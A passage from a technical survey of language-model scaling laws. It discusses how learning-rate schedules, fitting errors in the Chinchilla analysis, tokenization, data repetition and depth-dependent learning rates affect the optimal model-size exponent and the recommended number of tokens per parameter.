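up to constant factors. γ is the learning rate divided by the batch size and σ² is the noise in the data. The last term again doesn't shrink with more data. To make use of a larger budget, a developer has to choose a lower γ, which slows down learning in the middle term. The best compromise makes the best model size grow as C^(1/(1+q+sq)).

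If the rate decays, the optimizer can begin with large steps and still remove the noise at the end. The best size then grows as C^(1/(1+q)) for harder tasks, where s is below 1 − 1/q, and as C^(1/(2+sq)) for easier tasks. These results leave out logarithmic factors. A constant phase followed by decay gives the same powers as decay throughout.

In this theory, the schedule does change the exponent. In the team's main simulated example, s is 0.5 and q is 4. With a constant learning rate, the best model size grows as C^0.14 and the loss falls as C^(−0.29), where C is compute. With decay, the exponents are 0.20 and −0.40. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model grows by a factor of 2.7 with a constant rate and 4 with decay.

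Language models are far from that example. Their measured exponents are close to 0.5, where the theory allows decay to change the exponent much less. Combining the formulas shows that if the exponent with decay is a, the exponent with a tuned constant rate is at least a/(2(1 − a)). The two can therefore differ by at most 0.034 when a is 0.46, and by at most 0.01 when a is 0.49. Because q is above 1, all of these schedules give exponents below 0.5, so under this theory the choice of schedule can't turn a true value near 0.5 into the 0.73 or 0.88 reported in 2020.

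Decay raises the exponent in the theory, but it slightly lowered the exponent in Porian and colleagues' runs. This is probably because the theory assumes a learning rate tuned for each budget, whereas Porian and colleagues tested decay with the same peak rate of 0.003 for every model.

With γ held fixed, the noise term γσ² is constant and doesn't affect which model size is best. For harder tasks the exponent is then 1/(1+q), the same as with decay. The benefit of decay still grows with compute, because the noise keeps shrinking in the decayed runs but not in the constant-rate runs. Porian and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the gap in loss grew and the exponent hardly changed. The match is only suggestive, because they trained language models with AdamW and the theory covers plain gradient descent on a much simpler problem.

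In the theory, the extra loss from a fixed learning rate levels off at about γσ², and once it stops growing it no longer changes the exponent. If language models behave the same way, the error of 0.14 feared for trillion-token runs would never appear. Li, Chen and colleagues checked their formula against real language models of up to a billion parameters, but they tested how well it predicted loss curves for different schedules, not how the best model size grows.

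On this evidence, the theory and the experiments don't conflict. Decay affects the loss a great deal, but at the scales people have tested it changes the exponent by a few hundredths at most. Nobody has yet done a constant-rate scaling study with runs of hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers can avoid the question by adding a cooldown at each budget, an approach that Hägele and colleagues estimate takes less than half the compute of a full set of cosine runs.

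## Why do later studies still report different laws?

Studies that handle the schedule, the warmup and the counting carefully still report size exponents from about 0.45 to 0.58 and recommend from 4 to 192 tokens per parameter. The spread comes partly from how researchers fit the curve and partly from differences in the text and the training recipe. Some of it isn't a disagreement about scaling, because two studies can agree on the exponent and still recommend very different models.

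### Level and exponent

In the law for the best model size, N = k × C^a, the constant k sets the level, meaning how large the best model is at any one budget. Three invented laws show how a difference in level compares with a difference in the exponent:

| Law | Best size at 10^21 FLOPs | Best size at 10^24 FLOPs | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.50, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.9 billion | 91 billion | 20 at both |
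| Exponent 0.50, 192 tokens per parameter | 0.93 billion | 29 billion | 192 at both |
| Exponent 0.578, starting from 20 tokens per parameter | 2.9 billion | 156 billion | 20, falling to 7 |

The first two laws recommend model sizes that differ by a factor of 3.1 at every compute budget. The third law has a different exponent, so it agrees with the first at 10^21 FLOPs but recommends a model 1.7 times larger at 10^24. A developer can catch a wrong constant factor with one small experiment, but a wrong exponent only shows up after a large extrapolation.

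Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately distorted the Chinchilla model sizes and confirmed that miscounting every model's parameters by the same percentage changes only the level of the scaling law. They also added or subtracted a fixed number of parameters, as a study roughly does when it includes or omits an embedding table. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters in either direction moved α from 0.20 to 0.48. With β near 0.37, the exponent for optimal model size falls from about 0.65 to 0.43 over that range.

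The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their 50 models differ by 3.6% to 15.2% from the sizes calculated from the listed widths and depths. Refitting the law with either set of sizes gave about 20 tokens per parameter, so the mismatch had little effect on that ratio.

### A fit that stopped too early

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed a slight bend in the data for the low exponent, 0.46, from their fitted formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more mundane cause. They didn't have the raw measurements, so they recovered 240 runs from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading size and compute from each dot's position and the loss from its colour. Then they refitted the three-term formula:

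| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Size exponent | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |

The original team measured the misfit with a Huber loss, which squares small errors and penalizes large ones less than squaring would. They averaged the loss over the runs instead of summing it. With several hundred runs, this made the misfit so small that further improvements looked negligible, and the fitting program stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the lead researchers of the 2022 study confirmed this.

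The same bug explains the original paper's suspiciously narrow confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the 2022 team had fewer than 500. When the team refitted resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, the program again barely moved from its starting values, so the estimates were nearly identical.

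B is five times larger in the refit, but the differences between the two sets of constants largely cancel within the range of the data. E plus the data term comes to 2.28 nats under either set at 10 billion tokens, and to 2.00 and 2.01 at 100 billion. The two sets differ clearly only beyond that range, giving 1.85 and 1.90 at a trillion tokens. A fit can therefore match the measured losses closely and still be a poor guide to a much larger run.

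At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants give an optimal model size of 41 billion parameters, or 59 tokens per parameter. The refit gives 73 billion parameters, or 18 tokens per parameter, which is close to the 70 billion parameters of the model DeepMind trained. The published paper also rounds β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens and raises the optimal ratio to 93 tokens per parameter. Anyone who copies the constants from the published text inherits both errors.

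### How much can fitting choices change?

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers to see how often they give enough detail to catch this kind of mistake. Of these, 45 fit a quantified law, but only 28 describe how they fitted it and 19 share their analysis code. Fifteen don't explain how they counted parameters or compute. The survey itself wrongly lists Hoffmann and colleagues as leaving out embeddings, which their reported sizes include.

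They then refitted three sets of measurements many times over, changing one choice at a time. The sets were the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the runs that Porian and colleagues released, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Several choices mattered a lot:

- **Starting values.** A fitting program needs an initial guess for each constant. Starting from the published Chinchilla constants gave back almost exactly the published law, while a search over 4,500 starting points found a better fit to the same data.
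- **Range of runs.** Fits that used only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the optimum below 18 at budgets above 10^22 FLOPs. Fits that used only runs with at least 22 put it above 22.
- **Form of the law.** All three datasets came close to the Chinchilla law if the fit forced α and β to be equal. Left free, only the data from Porian and colleagues did.

The last result supports Chinchilla less strongly than it seems to, because equal α and β give an exponent of 0.5 whatever the data. The form Kaplan and colleagues used did much worse and repeatedly gave one token as the best dataset size.

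Li and colleagues made a checklist of what researchers should report about a scaling law. It covers the form of the law and its variables, the training set-up (with how the researchers counted parameters and chose the learning rate), the checkpoints and test data they used, and the details of the fit, including the starting values. Li and colleagues also advise fitting few constants at a time and covering a wide range of tokens per parameter.

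They recommend fixing the learning rate or setting it by a formula, because picking the best rate for each run gave them less stable fits. They suspect their own search was too coarse, so that each model missed its true best rate by a different amount. Porian and colleagues set the rate by a formula, but using a single fixed rate is riskier, as Pearce and Song's small models showed.

### What the newest studies report

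Four studies from 2026 give exponents along with enough detail to compare their methods.

The largest study is *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), by Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta. They trained 988 models that group raw bytes into segments internally ("latent" tokens) and 320 with ordinary tokenizers, on compute budgets of up to 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) covers models that read the same text several times. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) covers networks whose units either fire or stay silent, a design meant to save energy. Outside language, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) covers models for high-energy physics.

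| Study | Size exponent | Schedule | Tuning | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, latent tokens | 0.525 | Warmup, constant rate, final decay | One learning rate and batch size for all | Embeddings left out of N |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues, ordinary tokenizers | 0.50 | Same | Same | Same |
| Chai and Xiong, fixed pool of text | 0.52 to 0.53 | Decay matched to each run | One recipe, mostly with the Muon optimizer | Embeddings left out of N |
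| Saunders and colleagues | 0.56 | Cosine to a tenth of the peak | Learning rate set by width | All parameters |
| *How to scale your HEP ML models* | 0.49 to 0.55 | 8% warmup, cosine to a tenth | Learning rate and batch size predicted for each run | No vocabulary tables to leave out |

All the exponents are near 0.5, despite three kinds of schedule and very different amounts of tuning. The Meta result is a useful check on the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, who predicted that tuning would matter less at scale. Meta used one learning rate for every model, which should distort the exponent, but its smallest budget is 400 times larger than theirs.

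Saunders and colleagues used small compute budgets of at most 10^19 FLOPs, and their two vocabulary tables held 15% to 67% of all weights. Their exponent of 0.56 rises to 0.62 if N includes only one of the tables, and to 0.75 if it includes neither. Pearce and Song's small models show the same pattern.

The exponents are also not precise to the two decimal places reported. Saunders and colleagues got 0.45, 0.54 and 0.56 by fitting two, three and four compute budgets, and leaving out any one of the four gave results between 0.53 and 0.62. The physics study applied Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods to its own runs and got 0.52, 0.55 and 0.49. A gap of 0.05 between two papers may therefore not reflect a real difference.

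The physics case repeats the history of language models. The task is to identify which kind of particle started a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. Each jet contributes about 43 tokens, one for each particle or track. An earlier study by the ATLAS collaboration reported a size exponent of only 0.10, meaning that nearly all new compute should go into more data. *How to scale your HEP ML models* attributes the change from that result to better tuning and more data.

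The new experiments also suggest how a figure as low as 0.10 could arise. Until a model has seen a few hundred million jets, even a network of 10,000 parameters keeps improving quickly, so bigger models have no advantage. A fit that includes much of this early phase would find that the best size hardly grows. The earlier study also repeated its data on oversized networks, so its runs were not meant to be compute-optimal.

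### Different units, different levels

Published laws differ far more in level than in exponent. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best amount of English text is about 60 bytes per parameter whatever the tokenizer. That same amount of text is 13 tokens per parameter with a common tokenizer that averages 4.57 bytes per token, about 59 for a model that reads single characters, and about 10 with a tokenizer that merges several words into one token.

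Bytes aren't a universal unit either. The best ratio was 96 bytes per parameter for both Russian and Hindi, whose scripts need more bytes to encode the same content. Padding English with a meaningless byte after every real one raised the ratio from 62 to 91.

The best number of tokens per parameter also differs for other kinds of model. Diffusion language models produce text by gradually removing noise instead of predicting one token after another. In *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026), the best such model was 3.4 times smaller than the best ordinary one at the same compute, not counting embeddings. At fixed compute, tokens per parameter are inversely proportional to the square of model size, so the diffusion model had almost 12 times as many. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) gives 245 speech tokens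 per parameter at 10^21 FLOPs. That equals about 12 text tokens per parameter, since it takes roughly 20 speech tokens to carry as much as one text token.

How the data is represented can also affect the trend. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of writing a molecule as a string. The best number of tokens per parameter fell as compute grew for four of these notations, but the trend was not the same for all of them.

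### Better text or repeated text?

DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its exponent was close to Hoffmann and colleagues' on its main dataset but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues later got 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its higher exponent on OpenWebText2 to the higher quality of the text, arguing that models learn more per token from good text and so need less of it. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on some of the text more than once, because OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens and DeepSeek's budgets probably required more.

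The arithmetic partly supports this explanation. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek's largest budget as 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the best model at that budget trains on 20 tokens per parameter, it has 1.6 billion parameters and reads 32 billion tokens, about one pass through the collection. A model half that size would read the collection twice, and one a quarter of the size four times. Repetition would hurt the smaller models' results only at the largest budgets, which would make the fitted line steeper.

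But the handicap looks too small. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over the same text. They compared each run with one that saw the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte, followed

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, with z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

For the half-size model above, z is about 0.03 and the extra loss is about 0.0005 bits per byte, or 0.0015 nats per token. Halving the model size itself raises the loss by about ten times as much. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, so training for two passes is nearly as good as training on fresh data.

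Heavier repetition raises the exponent modestly. With a fixed pool of text, Chai and Xiong found that the best split had 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, compared with about 25 for fresh text, and that the exponent was 0.52 to 0.53. Model size and number of passes grew together until about five or six passes, after which more compute raised the loss. Repetition on this scale accounts for perhaps 0.03 of DeepSeek's exponent.

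The evidence that text quality explains the difference is no stronger. Changing the text moved the exponent by only 0.02 in Porian and colleagues' experiments, where the confidence intervals overlapped, and by 0.03 in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek also left embeddings out of its parameter count, which may explain part of the gap with Porian and colleagues but not the gap between its own two datasets. The most likely explanation is a mixture of these effects and ordinary fitting error. Rerunning the experiment on more fresh text of the same kind would show how much repetition contributed.

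Repetition matters more to developers who are running out of text, but studies give them conflicting advice. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and others favoured smaller models and more passes over the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting and recommends larger models and fewer passes at high compute. Chai and Xiong show that the best number of passes depends on what a study holds fixed. With a fixed pool of text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. When the pool grew in proportion to the model, it barely changed.

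### 192 tokens per parameter

*MiniCPM* (2024), a report on a family of small models, gives the highest recommendation for ordinary language models, at 192 tokens per parameter on average. The team trained six sizes from 40 million to 2 billion parameters and used short cooldowns to get six run lengths from each, from 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. Fitting the three-term formula gave α = 0.29 and β = 0.23, for a size exponent of about 0.44. The exponent is close to the original Chinchilla fit, but the recommended number of tokens per parameter is much higher.

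The *MiniCPM* team attributed its result to newer model designs, which it thought could absorb more text than the 2022 ones. To check this, the team read loss curves off a figure for Meta's Llama 2 models and estimated where each size would overtake the next. This gave 70 to 100 tokens per parameter, which the team calls a rough estimate. Porian and colleagues object that their models include most of the advances in Llama 2 and still do best at about 15 tokens per parameter.

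No run in the *MiniCPM* experiment went much beyond 60 tokens per parameter, so the figure of 192 is an extrapolation to three times the range of the data, made with the same formula that misled the 2022 team. Chai and Xiong used a recent optimizer and runs from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and their fit gives a best ratio of about 25 for fresh text.

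## How does depth change the best learning rate, and can that distort a scaling law?

Deeper models need smaller optimizer steps. In a 2026 experiment with text models, the best learning rate halved between 8 layers and 24. Researchers usually make models deeper as they make them bigger, so a scaling study that trains every size at one learning rate tunes some sizes worse than others, which can change the fitted exponent. In the most direct test, on image models, the exponent changed by 0.08 to 0.10. The error can raise or lower the exponent, depending on which runs it affects.

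### Why deeper models need smaller steps

A transformer carries a running sum through its layers. Each layer reads the sum, computes a correction and adds it back:

new x = x + α × f(x)

Here x is the running sum, f is the layer's computation, and α is a multiplier on the layer's output. In the simplest design, α is 1.

An optimizer step changes the weights of all layers at once. If the step is small, the change in the model's output is roughly the sum of the changes that each layer would cause alone. Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient, so the size of a step depends mostly on the learning rate η. The same is true of the versions of Muon, a newer optimizer, that fix the size of each update. Each layer then changes the output by about α × η, and a model with L layers changes it by up to

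L × α × η

This total stays the same at every depth only if η is proportional to 1/(L × α). The learning rate should therefore fall as 1/L if α stays at 1, fall as 1/√L if α is 1/√L, and stay constant if α is 1/L. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) derives this result for models whose weight matrices keep a fixed overall size during training. Fixing the weight size doesn't stop the small changes from adding up over the layers, contrary to the claim by the method's inventors that it made the learning rate independent of depth.

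The formula gives a worst case, in which every layer pushes the output in the same direction. If the layers' effects partly cancel, the best learning rate falls more slowly with depth.

Plain gradient descent has a different rule, because its steps are proportional to the gradient, which shrinks with α. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a learning rate inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.5, so a model three times deeper needs a rate about five times lower. They study the first step of plain gradient descent from random weights, so the rule doesn't carry over directly to language models, which developers train with Adam-like optimizers.

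### Rules for width and depth

A parameterization is a set of rules for how the initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates change as a model gets wider or deeper. With good rules, a developer can find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

The best-known set of rules, muP (maximal update parameterization), covers width. Every output of a layer is a sum over n inputs, where n is the width. After the first updates, the weight changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their n small contributions to the sum add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, the hidden layers therefore need a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The table that turns tokens into vectors has no such sum and needs a different rule, so a single rate for the whole model is a compromise.

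*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared muP with three alternatives by training tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. A learning rate could transfer from small models to large ones under all four, as long as each type of layer had its own rule for scaling the rate. The best combination for Adam was the standard parameterization with a constant rate for the embedding table and a rate proportional to 1/width elsewhere. A scaling study therefore needs some rule for the learning rate, but it doesn't have to use muP.

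Several extensions add depth:

| Rule | Multiplier on each layer's output | Learning rate in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| muP, with Adam | 1 | proportional to 1/width |
| Depth-muP, with Adam | 1/√depth | proportional to 1/(width × √depth) |
| CompleteP, with AdamW | 1/depth | proportional to 1/width |
| HyperP, with Muon and fixed-size weights | 1/√(2 × depth) | proportional to 1/(√depth × tokens^0.32) |

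The three depth rules follow the formula above. Depth-muP and HyperP shrink the layer outputs and the learning rate, while CompleteP shrinks the outputs enough that the learning rate needs no correction for depth.

### From 8 layers to 24

The hypersphere study, which introduced HyperP, also measured how far the best learning rate moves without a depth rule. The researchers trained text models of 8 to 24 layers, each with a width of 128 times its depth, on 10.4 billion tokens. They trained each model at ten learning rates from 0.002 to 0.020, with and without the Depth-muP rule. The fourth column below shows how much higher a model's loss is at 0.016, the best rate for 8 layers, than at its own best rate.

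| Layers | Parameters | Best rate without the depth rule | Extra loss at 0.016 without the rule (nats) | Best rate with the depth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 208 million | 0.016 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 570 million | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 1.24 billion | 0.010 | 0.068 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 2.31 billion | 0.008 | 0.069 | 0.016 |
| 24 | 3.90 billion | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.014 |

Without the rule, tripling the depth halved the best learning rate, a slightly larger drop than the square-root rule predicts (a factor of 1.7) but smaller than the worst case for unscaled layers (a factor of 3). With the rule, the best rate hardly changed, and using 0.016 everywhere raised the loss by at most 0.001 nats.

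At every depth, the best loss was 0.003 to 0.007 nats lower without the depth rule, so a team that tunes the learning rate separately for each model size gains nothing from it. The rule helps a team that tunes only once, on a small model, by avoiding an error of up to 0.07 nats.

Width also tripled in this experiment, so the drift can't be attributed strictly to depth. However, the theory predicts that width has no effect under this optimizer, and a rule containing only depth removed the drift, which supports that prediction. Every model was also trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest got 50 tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than 3.

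### Longer runs also need lower rates

Depth isn't the only thing that changes as a scaling study moves up in compute. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, trained models of 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters on 25 to 800 billion tokens, more than 250 runs in all. The best peak rate fell steadily as runs got longer. For the larger models they fitted

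best rate ∝ N^(−0.23) × D^(−0.32)

and the formula also predicted the best rates of a 7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. They used the model designs of GPT-3, where the sizes in the fit have 24 or 32 layers, so the N term is mostly an effect of width.

The drift with run length also appeared when they used muP. This makes sense, because muP adjusts for model width but not for training length. As a practical example of the drift, Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, but Bjorck and colleagues estimate that 0.000115 would have been best. They estimate that the higher rate increased the loss by no more than 0.027 nats.

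The hypersphere team found that the best learning rate for their own optimizer also falls in inverse proportion to run length raised to the power 0.32. For their 8-layer model, it fell from 0.0152 at 10.4 billion tokens to 0.0064 at 166 billion. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) proposes a steeper fall, in proportion to the inverse square root of run length. That would cut the rate by a factor of 4 over a sixteenfold longer run, compared with the measured 2.4.

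In Ajroldi and colleagues' formula, the best learning rate rises slightly with run length, as D^0.086, instead of falling. But they let the batch size grow with run length, and larger batches need higher rates. In the hypersphere study, the best rate grew as the batch size to the power 0.56. If the batch size grows as D^0.46, that alone raises the best rate as D^0.26, which cancels most of the D^(−0.32) decline.

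A single power law for the best learning rate may not hold over a wide range of scales. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, trained models of 22 to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens. At the larger scales, the best rates were higher than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. In the layers they studied, the output depends on the direction of the weights and hardly at all on their length, so the effect of a step depends on how far it turns the weights. In long runs at low rates, the weights take a long time to settle at a stable length, and a somewhat higher rate shortens this phase.

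This error can waste compute. Yang and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for the 707-million-parameter model at 100 billion tokens from shorter runs that used 13% of the full run's compute. Training at the predicted rate would have needed 17% more compute to reach the best loss. When they extrapolated the turning of the weights instead of the learning rate, the extra compute was only 1.2%.

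### How a mistuned rate bends a scaling law

A wrong learning rate changes the size exponent only if it moves the lowest points of the IsoFLOP curves by different amounts at different budgets. Depth and run length move those points in opposite directions.

In the hypersphere sweep, going from 12 layers to 16 more than doubles the parameters and lowers the loss by 0.088 nats when each model uses its best learning rate. If both models use a rate of 0.016, the loss falls by only 0.031 nats, so extra size appears to help very little. Small models would then look best for longer, and the fitted exponent would come out too low over that range. Above 16 layers, the extra loss from keeping the rate at 0.016 levels off at about 0.07 nats, and the gains from size look normal again.

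So a rate that gets too high as models deepen lowers the exponent, which is the opposite of the error in 2020.

Run length has the opposite effect. A learning rate that suits short runs is too high for long ones, which raises the exponent in the same way as leaving out learning-rate decay.

The formula from Bjorck and colleagues suggests that the best learning rate changes little along one IsoFLOP curve, because the effects of model size and training length nearly cancel. At a fixed budget, a model half the size trains on twice as many tokens. The smaller size raises its best rate by 17% and the longer run lowers it by 20%, so the rate falls by about 6% overall. The best rate changes much more between budgets. If N and D both grow as the square root of compute, a tenfold larger budget needs a rate about half as high. A study that used one rate throughout would then mistune all the models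 on a given curve by a similar factor, which raises the curve but moves its lowest point much less. This may be why Limisiewicz and colleagues got exponents near 0.5 with a single rate. The calculation assumes a fixed batch size and uses a formula fitted to models of at least 760 million parameters, so it is a weak guide to smaller ones.

How much a given learning-rate error raises the loss also depends on the training recipe. *Dobb* (2026), which proposes a new way of rescaling updates, reports that a rate off by a factor of two raised the loss by about 0.009 nats. In the hypersphere sweep, doubling the best rate of the 24-layer model raised it by 0.07. The effect of a tuning error can therefore be smaller or larger than that of choosing a model twice the best size, which raises the loss by about 0.015 nats.

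A wrong rate can also bend the curve of loss against compute. The hypersphere team scaled their models from 8 to 24 layers again, this time with 50 tokens per parameter at every size, and tuned each recipe only on the smallest model. These are the losses for their optimizer with the HyperP rules and with one fixed rate:

| Layers | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with HyperP | Loss with one fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
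| 8 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 2.480 | 2.485 |
| 12 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 2.219 | 2.210 |
| 16 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 2.053 | 2.050 |
| 20 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.931 | 1.956 |
| 24 | 6.0 × 10^21 | 1.837 | 1.902 |

The fixed rate did slightly better at 12 and 16 layers and clearly worse at 24, where it was probably about three times too high. By the team's conversion, the gap at 24 layers is equivalent to about 2.3 times the compute. They fitted each column with a power law plus a constant, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant was 0.85 with HyperP and 1.62 with the fixed rate. Although the data, architecture and optimizer were the same, anyone forecasting from the fixed-rate curve would have predicted that progress was about to stall.

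This experiment can't give a size exponent, because the team fixed the number of tokens per parameter in advance. It also can't separate the effects of depth and run length, since both grew together.

### The test on image models

In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the size exponent by fitting the scaling law to two versions of one family of models that generate images by removing noise. In one version, the settings followed rules for width and depth, including CompleteP's 1/depth multiplier. In the other, every model used the standard parameterization and the same learning rate, tuned on a model with 4 layers and 22 million active parameters.

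| Method | Size exponent with the rules | Size exponent with one rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point of the loss curves | 0.505 | 0.588 |
| IsoFLOP curves | 0.481 | 0.581 |

A scaling law fitted using the same learning rate for every model predicts that the best models are larger, and trained on less data, than they should be. The predicted model size is too large by a factor of about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 2 after a thousandfold increase.

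In a separate sweep, Ge and colleagues kept the width fixed and varied the depth from 4 to 32 layers. With the rules, the best learning rate stayed within one grid step of 0.001. Without them, it fell as the models got deeper, and some of the deepest models became unstable at high rates.

The comparison of exponents is a less clean test of depth because the models in that family had 16 or 32 layers and grew mostly in width. The rules also change the initial weights, the weight decay and the layer multipliers as well as the learning rate. The 0.08 to 0.10 difference is therefore the effect of the whole parameterization, although Ge and colleagues attribute it to the mistuned rate.

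A penalty on deep models should lower the exponent, so the direction of the change needs an explanation. Ge and colleagues say only that the penalty varies systematically with scale. One clue is that the loss of several large models jumped suddenly late in training. If long runs were hurt most by these jumps, extra training would look less useful and larger models would look better. In the width sweep without the rules, the best learning rate was about 0.0001 for the smallest model and 0.0006 for the larger ones, the reverse of what muP predicts. A rate tuned on a small model could therefore be both too low for the wide models and too high for the deep ones.

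Tuning on one small model can bias the exponent for text models too. The exact number probably doesn't apply to text, because the models in this experiment use a different loss and a constant learning rate after warmup, and no version of the experiment adjusted the rate for run length. Still, the shift is about as large as those that Pearce and Song, and Porian and colleagues, found when they tuned small text models separately at each size.

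### What the older studies did about it

The rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues used to set the peak rate for most of their runs is equation D.1 in their appendix:

rate = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used a formula that lowers the learning rate by about 0.0003 for every tenfold increase in parameter count. The formula gives a rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters, and the paper warns that it breaks down at around that scale.

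The formula depends only on N, so a shallow, wide model gets the same rate as a deep, narrow one with equally many parameters. The rate under Depth-muP also depends only on N, because it is proportional to 1/(width × √depth) and N grows as depth × width², which makes the rate proportional to 1/√N. But if the layers have no multiplier and the rate has to fall as 1/depth, the best rate depends on the model's shape as well as N. In that case, the 2020 comparison of shapes, from 6 layers to 48, gave some shapes a worse rate than others.

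The formula probably lowers the learning rate too slowly as models grow. Between a million and a billion parameters, it lowers the rate by a factor of 3.8, while the trend that Porian and colleagues found by tuning lowers it by a factor of 12. Newer studies instead fit the curve to measured best rates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* calls this a key part of comparing model sizes fairly. Its power law adds a constant to the model size because the best rate levels off for very small models.

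Porian and colleagues' reproduction started from one learning rate for every model size instead of using equation D.1, so their later tuning may have fixed a problem that was milder in the 2020 runs. Their final recipe tuned the rate by model size, but their larger models were both deeper and wider, so the tuning can't separate the effect of depth from that of width. The fitted rule in *Dobb* also mixes the effects of width, depth and run length, as the paper acknowledges. This matters little for the scaling law's exponent as long as every size trains close to its best rate. But the tuned formula applies only to one family of model shapes, so a team that scales depth faster or slower than Porian and colleagues did would have to tune again.

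## Do deeper models follow the same scaling law?

Deeper models seem to follow the same law as long as they also get wider, which is how most scaling studies have grown their models. The effect of adding only layers or only width is less clear. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) proposes a formula that implies the size exponent would drop from 0.50 to 0.40 if only width grew. Experiments that directly vary a model's shape suggest a smaller effect, and poor tuning explains up to half of the disadvantage of very deep models.

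### Why the 2020 law leaves out depth

Kaplan and colleagues tested the effect of model shape by fixing the number of weights in the layers, roughly 12 × depth × width², and trading depth against width. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a small change in loss. A 6-layer model of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of width 1,600. By the paper's scaling law, doubling the number of parameters lowers loss by 5%, so closing a 3% gap would take about 1.5 times as many parameters.

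Model shape was also why the team left embeddings out of N. When the team plotted loss against all parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on separate curves. Without the embedding tables, the curves merged into one, except for models with fewer than 2 layers or extreme proportions. The tables separate the curves because a shallow model has to be wider to hold the same number of layer weights, and wider models have larger tables. With 10 million layer weights, a 2-layer model has about 33 million weights in its tables, and a 12-layer model about 14 million. The extra table weights do little to reduce the loss, so the shallow model appears to need more parameters to reach the same loss.

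Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't be lazy* that the shape experiment trained every model on the same number of tokens, far from a compute-optimal split, and used a parameterization that puts deep models at a disadvantage.

Hoffmann and colleagues took their models' proportions from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones. They made the models slightly shallower than that work recommended because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. Depth in their model family grew roughly as width^0.67, so their 2022 law describes models that got deeper and wider together.

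### Splitting size into width and depth

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, replaced the single size term in the 2022 formula with two:

L = E + P/width^p + Q/depth^q + B/D^β

They fitted it to 203 of the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, after dropping the 40 with the highest loss. They estimated the width exponent p at 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent q at 1.2 ± 0.3. Both are compatible with 1. If q is 1, doubling the depth halves the part of the loss that depth controls.

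The evidence for the depth exponent is the weaker of the two, because width and depth increased together in these models, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the team refitted resampled data, q averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with an uncertainty of 0.3. One possible reason is that the fitting program barely moved from its starting values, as happened with the original Chinchilla confidence intervals.

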